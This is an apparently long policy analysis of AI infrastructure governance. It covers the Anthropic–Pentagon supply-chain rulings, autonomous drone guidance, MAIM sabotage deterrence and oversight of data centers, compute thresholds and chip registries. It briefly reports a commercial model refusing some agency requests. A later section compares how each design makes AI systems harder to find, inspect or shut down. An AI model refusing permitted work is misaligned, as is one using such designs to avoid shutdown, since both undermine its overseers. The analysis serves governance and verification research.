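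A supplier can also shape a model openly. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could be as disruptive as switching the model off, but unlike a hidden defect, it is likely to show up in tests that use realistic requests.

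The supplier's most dependable power is probably to withhold the next model. An army can keep running the copy it has, but only the developer can provide a successor built on the same training. To guard against this, an army can keep contracts with several developers or, at far greater cost, train its own model.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system. She decided that Congress meant covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. She also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

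Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a research group aligned with President Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work. That is a reason to settle the terms before deployment or choose another supplier, but it does not by itself show that Anthropic would sabotage its product.

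On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. The law covers attempts to sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The judges decided that manipulation did not require a bad motive and considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

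CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that this reading could turn ordinary license terms into a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that Congress had been concerned with deception by hostile actors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

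On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed decisions that favored the president's administration in three major cases since 2018. If the September ruling stands, an AI company that openly limits military use could lose all its Pentagon business, even if it has no way to switch off its AI remotely.

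### Drones that lose their radio link

A commander can have full authority over a weapon and still lose the ability to stop it. Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, which an operator steers using live video from the drone's camera. The video and the steering commands travel by radio. A jammer near the target drowns out these signals with noise, and hills or buildings can block them as the drone descends. The operator is therefore most likely to lose control in the last few hundred meters.

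In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operator's skill. Jamming was a major cause, along with technical faults and poor flying.

Both armies responded in part by replacing the radio with a thin fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Radio noise does not affect the cable, so the operator can watch and steer until impact and can still call off the attack. But the spool adds weight, and the cable's length limits the drone's range. The cable can also snag or break.

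The other response was to put guidance software on the drone. In the simplest version, the operator flies the drone toward the target and marks the target on the screen. A small onboard computer compares each new video frame with the last, finds the marked object and adjusts the course to keep it in view. If the radio link fails, the computer completes the attack. Other software compares the ground below with stored images, so the drone can find its way without satellite navigation, which is also easy to jam.

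Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The average number of drones needed for one hit is

1 ÷ chance of success,

so it would fall from between 5 and 10 to about 1.3 or 1.4. Bondar's own figures were eight or nine drones without the software and one or two with it.

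These estimates come from the war, not a controlled test, and drones with better software may also have had better crews. Watling and Reynolds' figures imply a success rate of 20 to 40 percent for drones in general. Against that baseline, the software would make a drone about two to four times as effective, rather than four to eight. Even the lower estimate explains why armies want the software. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit.

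### What a human can still stop

With the simplest guidance software, a person still chooses the target. While the link works, the operator can break off the attack or pick another target. After the link fails, nobody can stop or redirect the drone, even if a civilian car drives into view or soldiers in the target vehicle try to surrender. At 100 kilometers per hour, a drone covers the last 500 meters in 18 seconds, so the period without human control is short.

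Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases used AI to continue along a planned route when they lost their signal. People had selected the target aircraft in advance, but they could not recall a drone after it lost contact.

The human role is smaller still if the software also looks for targets. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets on its own, using a small Nvidia computer. If this description is right, the person who launches a V2U chooses the area it searches but not the specific target. Ukraine has an interest in stressing the danger of Russian weapons, and it did not publish measurements of how well the drone distinguished military vehicles from civilian ones.

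Neither a chip maker nor a developer could likely stop such a drone. The Chip Security Act concerns advanced chips for data centers, not the small processors on drones, and a drone without a radio link cannot receive an order to shut down. Any remaining limits have to be built into the software before launch. A 2023 Pentagon directive required autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they could not, they had to end the attack or ask an operator for further instructions. A drone that has lost its link cannot ask, so it would have to end the attack.

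## Leaving AI sites exposed on purpose

A government that cannot switch off a rival's AI remotely may still be able to sabotage or bomb the data center where it runs. Burial, air defense and dispersal are all meant to reduce this vulnerability. But some strategists think that the vulnerability helps keep the peace and that the leading powers should leave their largest AI sites exposed to one another.

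The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, and has four steps:

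1. No major power can tolerate a rival's sole possession of superintelligence.
2. AI projects are easy to sabotage.
3. Each power knows this and watches the others' projects.
4. A power that races for superintelligence should therefore expect sabotage, so none of them races.

The three men expect rivals to behave this way, and they also want governments to help the arrangement last. Doing so would affect how governments and companies build data centers.

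### Where an exposed data center would stand

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centers in remote places, as the superpowers did with their missile silos, so that a strike would kill few people. They also want rivals to be able to see what each site does. If a government can tell a superintelligence project from a data center that serves ordinary customers, it has less reason to attack both. They compare this openness to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check for hidden military preparations.

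They also favor formal understandings that neither side will fortify its sites. They estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long as building on the surface, so a country that buried its data centers would fall behind. Figures from the bunker builder Larry Hall suggest a smaller difference, though he builds much smaller facilities.

The model for such an understanding is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses to two sites each. Its supporters reasoned that a country able to shoot down its rival's missiles might believe it could strike first and survive, and that the rival would then build more missiles or fire early in a crisis. Under MAIM, a buried or dispersed data center would have the same effect as a missile defense, because a government that could no longer stop a dangerous project by sabotage would have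 to accept the project or start a larger war.

Secrecy would be just as damaging, because a government that cannot find a rival's project has to guess how advanced it is. A defender of MAIM, in a reader comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, suggested that states might agree to keep their computing capacity centralized even after technology made that unnecessary. The commenter added that a state could threaten to sabotage any large underground data center during construction. The builder would then be most vulnerable during the years of digging, before the rock offered protection.

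In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney advises supporters of MAIM not to pursue the highest of RAND's five security levels, so that rivals can see into a project and disrupt it by hacking instead of bombing. Weaker security would also make the model weights easier for the rival government to steal, and possibly for terrorists too.

An owner can be more selective about physical protection. Nets and guns that stop cheap drones would not stop a superpower's missiles, so a data center could have them and remain exposed to a rival superpower. Data halls inside mountains and nationwide dispersal, which the Emirates are considering, would undermine MAIM if a superpower used them for its most advanced AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, seems to allow for this distinction, because the only hardening it advises against is the kind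 that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

### Why a rival's lead might be intolerable

A government would have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival might use it to develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, or might lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival would most likely gain such an advantage through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next.

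Wildeford and Delaney doubt the lead would become large enough. They wrote that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal the models it failed to build. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. That is possible, but any estimate of the danger then depends on a forecast of how fast the recursion would go.

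In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that advanced AI would end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to disable nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once and could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off any network.

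Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were impossible. In early 2026 his colleague Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saw little sign that American or Chinese officials expected a sudden and decisive AI advantage. He expects progress to be gradual and uneven across fields, so neither side would have to fear a single moment when the other became dominant.

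### How long sabotage could delay a project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list several ways to sabotage AI without bombs: poisoning the training data, corrupting the weights or gradients, disrupting the software that handles faulty chips, and attacking the cooling or power. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most developers have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

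*Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that represents only its author's views, argues that these attacks would delay a project but not stop it. Developers monitor training runs closely, so they would probably notice the damage and go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In war games the author took part in, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both slowed down but neither stopped. The author warns that the sample was small.

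Even very destructive bombing might not cause a long delay while the defender's computing capacity is growing fast. Suppose that capacity triples every year, as the world total did in 2025, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. If new chips keep arriving as planned, the country's capacity after t years, as a multiple of what it had before the attack, is

3ᵗ − 0.9.

It returns to 1 when 3ᵗ = 1.9, after about seven months. The defender could also concentrate its surviving chips. If the leading project had used a tenth of the country's chips, and a tenth of the country's chips survived, the government could give them all to the project, which would then have as many as before.

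This calculation is optimistic for the defender, because an attacker could also hit the unfinished halls meant for the new chips and could keep attacking. Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would cause a longer delay, but it would also widen the war and stop deliveries to many other countries.

Bombing would not erase what the developers had learned. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could rebuild, move the training to other sites and keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. Delaney lists assassinating leading AI researchers among the steps China might consider, which reflects how much of a project lies outside its buildings.

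The defender could also prepare by burying or dispersing its sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this would divert resources from research, and that a country would reveal hostile intentions if it hardened its project while refusing to negotiate. The financial objection is weak, because long-distance fiber is cheap and burial might add only about a tenth to the cost of a campus. The delay from building this way would matter more, especially for buried sites.

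Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might only hold back superintelligence for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable. By that standard, a few years' delay would be a success if both sides used the time to negotiate, but much less useful if the victim spent it dispersing its data centers.

### How a government would know when to strike

To use the threat well, each side has to know how close the other is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons why this is difficult:

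- Chips and data centers are an unreliable measure of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. China's DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can detect it.
- Many companies, some with several sites, develop advanced AI.
- Spying on a project to monitor it looks much like spying to copy it, so the monitoring itself can raise tensions.

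Mistakes in either direction would be dangerous. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and responds with sabotage, and China retaliates. In the opposite case, American spies overlook a powerful new design and China gains the lead that MAIM was supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce the danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government would need information from inspections to know when to make the threat. The government could threaten other targets instead, but the rival would have reason to resist such blackmail.

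The two sides also disagree about what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as the trigger. MIRI objects that by then it would be almost too late to respond. Companies also automate their research gradually, and no single step clearly justifies an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most forecasts give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying how destructive an attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a company could automate most of its research without any visible event.

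MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. That limit would be easier to monitor, since a satellite can photograph a gigawatt campus long before anyone knows what it will train. But countries would have to give up or postpone many of the benefits of advanced AI, and a rival could strike a site just because it was being built.

### The risk of a wider war

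A government might see the danger and still not dare to strike. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike would be even more dangerous because, according to Delaney, China does not appear to have long-range missiles that the United States could recognize in flight as non-nuclear.

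In the first major critique from RAND, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other for an excuse to attack. They doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also questioned whether the threat of attack would persuade a rival to stop its project, since stopping would lose it about as much as having the project destroyed.

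Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can help even if it doesn't stop every project. A rival that expects sabotage if it starts a recursion may choose a slower and safer method. Attackers could also start with small disruptions to show they are serious and give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja see such sabotage as self-defense against an attempt at total domination.

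They also argue that MAIM works even if the victim cannot identify the attacker. This fits poorly with using small disruptions as a warning. A developer whose cooling system fails for no clear reason doesn't know who wants it to stop or what it would have to change, and may not even know that it was attacked.

Delaney has put numbers on the main steps of the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down:

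0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

These are one researcher's judgments, but they show that a result can be unlikely even when each step needed to reach it is fairly likely. A builder who accepted these judgments would not leave a campus exposed on the assumption that MAIM would probably keep the peace.

### Two readings of the Cold War

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In his view, peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless. He therefore wants the United States to hide, disperse, defend and harden parts of its AI infrastructure. He also wants it to promise not to attack China's AI projects and to keep its own AI from falling far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient instead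 of trying to win or slow the race.

Both readings of the Cold War have some basis, because the superpowers left their cities exposed but protected the weapons they would use to retaliate. The two readings differ on what kind of target a data center is. If it is about to produce a model that could disarm a rival, protecting it is like building a missile defense, and the rival may strike before the protection is finished. If AI progress is gradual and the data center mainly supports the economy and the army, protecting it removes a reason to strike.

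This leads to opposite advice on most features of a site:

| Feature | To preserve MAIM | To survive an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remote location | Yes, so that a strike harms fewer civilians | Useful if it puts the site out of reach |
| Nets and guns against cheap drones | Acceptable | Yes |
| Burial | No | Yes, for the most important sites |
| Many sites | No, keep advanced AI in a few | Yes |
| Openness to rivals | Yes | Only enough to reassure them |

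A company can use the same chips to train a new model one month and serve customers the next, so a rival cannot tell from the building alone which kind of target it is.

### Iraq after the Osirak raid

Critics of MAIM fear that an attack would drive an AI program into hiding. The best historical comparison is Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor in Iraq that eight Israeli F-16s destroyed on June 7, 1981, before it began operating.

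Israel had tried smaller steps first. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that Israeli agents damaged two reactor cores in an explosion at a French factory in 1979 and may have killed three engineers who worked for the Iraqi program. Iraq continued the program anyway, which suggests that gradual sabotage may not persuade a determined government to stop.

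After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back a leading nuclear physicist he had imprisoned and told him to help build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so international inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor while the new program continued out of their sight. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories, hide heat sources, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion but leave the frame standing for quick repairs.

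Defenders of the raid say it still worked, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon when the Gulf War began in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose case Reiter considers the best argued, says Iraq had to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved very difficult. Reiter answers that Osirak was a poor source of plutonium. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, and the CIA estimated that the reactor could make about 1 kilogram a year, though Israel estimated 8. French technicians worked there every day and would probably have noticed any diversion. Reiter adds that other technical problems would have prevented a bomb by 1991.

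Drawing on newer Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route but also set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Carpenter and Grufman, in a summary of the article, quote its judgment that the most important result was "a transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts. Reiter disagrees about when the weapons program began, dating Saddam's order to build a bomb to 1979, before the raid. Both scholars agree that the raid pushed Iraq toward secrecy and a greater effort.

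*Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on the raid as a model for others, concludes that such strikes mainly buy time and that later ones work less well because governments disperse and harden their sites. Iran's mountain plant at Fordow is an example of such hardening. But the evidence is thin because attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

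An AI program could copy only some of Iraq's methods. It could spread its work over many ordinary-looking data centers, but it could not hide a gigawatt of heat in one place, and it would still need chips from a few well-known factories. Osirak shows what can follow an actual attack, while supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of one will be enough. If the threat failed even once and an attack followed, the victim would have the same reasons as Iraq to hide what it built next.

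### What the 2026 strikes add

None of the attacks on data centers in 2026 aimed to stop a superintelligence project, so they do not test MAIM directly. They show that governments at war will attack data centers, and that cheap weapons can disable one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime, and that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. But a strike to prevent superintelligence might have to happen while the two countries were at peace.

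Distance also makes American sites harder to attack. Iran attacked its neighbors with drones from a stock that some experts put as high as 80,000, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). China would have to reach sites in Tennessee or Texas by smuggling in weapons, by hacking, or with missiles that the United States might mistake for a nuclear attack.

Ukraine hit data centers inside Russia, a nuclear-armed country, and Russia kept its response conventional. This is only weak evidence that such a strike can avoid provoking a nuclear response, because the two countries had already been at war for years and losing Yandex's servers did not threaten Russia's survival.

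In 2026, officials in the Emirates and Russia turned to underground data centers because of drones and missiles, not a contest over superintelligence. The same designs would also shield an advanced AI project from sabotage. If the United States and China ever agreed to leave their AI sites exposed to each other, they would also have to agree on how much protection each could keep against everyone else.

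## How each design affects oversight and shutdown

Bombing a data center is the most violent way to stop an AI system. A government with legal authority over the site can instead order the operator to stop, cut the power or send the police, as long as it knows the site exists. Control over an AI system therefore consists of four abilities, which different people may hold:

- to know that the system exists
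- to inspect what it does
- to stop it as its operator
- to stop it against the operator's will

A design that protects AI from attack can weaken some of these abilities without affecting others. For example, burying a data center makes it harder for an enemy to destroy, but the operator can still switch it off just as easily.

### What each ability depends on

Large AI sites are easy to find because they use so much electricity and release so much heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This conclusion relies on a single test, in which software recognized every such site in its sample of images but missed all four smaller ones. Small data centers look much like other commercial buildings, though intelligence agencies may be better at finding them than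 researchers who use public images.

Sales records can account for more of the world's AI chips than satellite images can. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced about 78 percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The sites that Epoch AI had located by September held only 44 percent of the world's capacity. Tracing owners is possible because few companies make AI chips and a few very large companies buy most of them. But the records often don't show which building the chips are in.

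A photograph of a data center also reveals little about the work inside. Satellite images are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). Inspectors need to enter the building, measure its power use and network traffic, or see its records. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari describes a proposal in which these companies would total each customer's use and issue a warning as it approached a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

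To stop a system, its operator needs a working connection to the chips and authority over the people who run them. Anyone else has to cut off something the system needs, such as electricity or its network connection, or force the staff to shut it down. A site with its own gas turbines keeps running after the utility disconnects it, but officials can still close the gas pipeline or enter the building.

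Stopping a system does not erase its weights, so a lasting shutdown also requires control over the copies or over the places that could run them.

### How the designs compare

The table rates each design from the perspective of the government where the hardware is located, unless an entry names someone else. The ratings are rough judgments based on heat, ownership and legal authority.

| Design | Know it exists | Inspect it | Stop it as operator | Stop it against the operator's will |
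|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open campus | High: satellites show its cooling and power lines | High: one site to enter | High: one control room | High: power, police or, for a rival, weapons |
| Buried campus | High: heat, power lines and years of digging | High with a right of entry, low without | High | High for the host government, lower for a rival |
| Several large sites of one company | High: satellites can see each site | Fairly high: more sites to visit | High: one company coordinates them | Fairly high: officials must close all the sites |
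| Many small sites | Medium: sales records help more than satellites | Medium: too many to visit often | High with one owner, lower with many | Medium: many sites to find and close |
| Volunteer network | Medium: the project may be public, but its computers are hard to locate | Low: records and hardware have many owners | Medium today, low without a coordinator | Low: remaining members can continue |
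| AI carried in devices | Medium: the product is known, but each device is hard to trace | Low after sale or launch | High with a radio link, none without | Low: one device at a time |
| Site abroad | High | Medium: the host must agree | High unless the host seizes the site | High for the host, medium for the company's home government |
| Site in orbit | High: radar tracks satellites | Low: nobody can enter | High while the link works | Medium: legal orders or loss of ground stations |

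AI is much harder to control when it runs on volunteer networks or on devices with no network connection than when it runs in buried data centers or across a network of large sites run by one company.

### Burial and several large sites

Burial hides the chips, but the site still needs power lines and has to release its heat. Its construction is also hard to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments already have ways to detect underground construction. Iran began building its Fordow enrichment plant in secret, but American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, more than two years before the plant started enriching uranium.

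Getting inside a buried site is harder than finding it. Iran, for example, kept international inspectors out of Fordow after the 2025 bombing. A treaty that allowed burial could give inspectors a right of entry from the start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests comparing the building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, which could reveal hidden rooms with undeclared chips. Cameras could then show whether anyone moved chips or tampered with the inspectors' equipment.

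Work split among several large sites would also be hard to hide. In Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt training run, even the smallest of the 23 sites had 300 megawatts of power available, 30 times the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. Laying the 4,800 kilometers of fiber between the sites would require permits and construction crews.

Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz make a similar argument in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train the most advanced models, even if the training is spread across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases and have cloud providers share information about very large customers. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between sites and therefore less new fiber.

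A company's managers can stop all its sites with one decision. An outside authority has a harder job, because each site may hold a full copy of the model, which also helps a training run survive a missile strike. If officials closed half the sites, the others could continue at half the capacity. A court order to the company would solve most of this problem if all the sites were in one country, but if they were in five countries, five governments might have to cooperate.

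### A network without an off switch

Kryś and colleagues consider decentralized training a much greater challenge to governments than training across several sites run by one company. In a fully decentralized network, a computer can join without anyone's approval. The computers check one another's work and exchange results directly, so the network can reorganize after losing one. No company exists to receive a shutdown order, and no single server coordinates the work.

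Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download makes the model harder to withdraw, but running it for many users still takes specialized chips. These are mostly in large clusters that few people can afford, and a government can regulate those clusters. If members of a decentralized network could pool their own computers to run a powerful model, the government would lose that option too. Developers of decentralized AI recognize this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

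A government could still hold people responsible for current projects. A court could order Pluralis, the company behind the Agora run, to stop. A registry of advanced chips would have shown who owned the ones used to train Covenant-72B.

Projects that use home computers would be harder to oversee because proposed treaties mainly track specialized AI chips. Baker and colleagues warn that checks on these chips would lose much of their value if thousands of consumer devices could do the forbidden work. Kryś and colleagues still expect large technology companies to keep their lead, because low-communication methods change how developers connect chips but do not reduce the number they need. They also expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

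### Devices, foreign sites and satellites

A company that puts AI in cars or drones can keep records of what it sold and test the software before delivery, but it cannot recall a device that has lost its connection. A small attack drone stops when its battery runs out, but a machine that can recharge itself may keep going. A government could limit how long and where these devices operate, as the Pentagon did for autonomous weapons in 2023, and also require an off switch that someone nearby can reach.

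When a data center is abroad, the owner's home government gives up some control to the host government, which can send in police, disconnect the power or take over the building. The home government can still give legal orders to a company based in its territory and withhold replacement chips, but it needs the host's consent to send inspectors.

Radar stations can track data centers in orbit. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps legal authority over it and can order the operator to shut it down. If the operator refuses, officials can't enter the satellite, and they can't cut its power because it runs on sunlight. They could seize the ground stations, but a satellite that already had its instructions might keep running without them.

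### Compute thresholds in current law

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which a law or treaty imposes duties. Developers can estimate this amount before training begins, so regulators can apply the threshold before there is a model to test.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also set compute-based reporting requirements for developers and for cloud companies with large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

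California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws for the most advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The National Law Review reports that the heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The state reviews these definitions every year.

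Today's largest campuses would reach these amounts quickly. Suppose each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed with 16-bit numbers. Colossus 2 would reach California's threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ (1,475,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 170,000 seconds,

or about two days. It would pass the European threshold in less than five hours. A government that knows the campus exists therefore still needs to know what its owner has trained there.

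The law mostly relies on developers to report these figures, and Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage their risks and letting government bodies verify what they say.

### Advanced models below the threshold

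A high threshold can miss some of the most capable models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that regulators should consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said many recent gains came from better algorithms and that Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible.

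Other experts have wanted to raise the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to set the European limit at 10²⁶ because training runs had grown so much. Raising the limit would spare smaller developers, but Anthropic's figures show that it could also exempt leading ones. The Carnegie Endowment warned in October 2025 that better algorithms could produce riskier models below California's limit.

The new figures also worry people who want a treaty based on computing capacity. backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that unmonitored clusters might become dangerous sooner than treaty designers had assumed. A commenter replied that "most" Claude models did not mean all of them, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more computation. The treaty's usefulness depends on how much computation dangerous abilities require, which Anthropic's figures do not show. But if that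 requirement keeps falling, a fixed threshold will miss more of the dangerous models each year.

Volunteer networks could soon reach the computing thresholds in AI laws. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the European threshold of 10²⁵. If the largest volunteer runs kept growing 20-fold a year, as they have since 2020, they would reach the European threshold about a year after that run and California's threshold of 10²⁶ less than a year later. California's heaviest duties might still not apply, because they cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a volunteer network may not earn that much or be a company.

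### Finding the chips

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found through modeling that scattered hardware can exceed some compute thresholds at extra cost. Rahman therefore recommends adding chip tracking, whistleblower protections, financial investigations, and limits on the speed and memory of unregistered clusters. These measures give a government other ways to find chips that satellites might miss.

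A chip registry would list the owner and location of every AI chip from the factory onward. This is practical for new chips because few companies make the processors and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip through testing, packaging and installation, and allowing transfers only to places that inspectors monitor.

Chips sold before the registry opened are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million have no known owner. If the world's computing capacity kept tripling each year, all the chips sold before the registry opened would provide only a third of that capacity after one year and a ninth after two. Opening the registry early would therefore leave fewer chips to find. But even a small share could become dangerous if better algorithms let developers do more with old chips.

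The registry also needs a minimum size for inclusion, which some treaty proposals set very low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would monitor clusters with as little capacity as 16 H100s and prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would prohibit training only above 10²⁷ operations, a limit a thousand times higher.

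A low power threshold for oversight would cover many more sites. According to a 2023 estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centers were above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts. Visiting every site in the larger group once a year could require more than 80 inspections a day. A workable system would probably have owners of small sites register and file reports, and send inspectors mainly to large or suspicious sites.

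Electricity records can help investigators choose those sites. Scher and colleagues propose investigating facilities that use unusually large amounts of power and then inspecting them in person. They note that countries can share these records more easily than most intelligence. Electricity records alone cannot show that a facility runs AI, since factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power day and night, but investigators can check the records against sales records and building permits.

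Employees may know about violations that satellites and meters miss. A project needs people to buy chips, install them and write the software, and any of these people could report one. Whistleblower protections need no new technology, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of six papers by its researchers and colleagues describes them as easy to implement. These protections work best where employees can trust the courts, and less well for small sites with few staff.

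### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can detect AI training through telemetry, the automatic measurement of the chips' activity. Training uses power, memory and network connections differently from other work, and software can learn to recognize these patterns without reading the owner's data. Ansari reports that one such program identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model.

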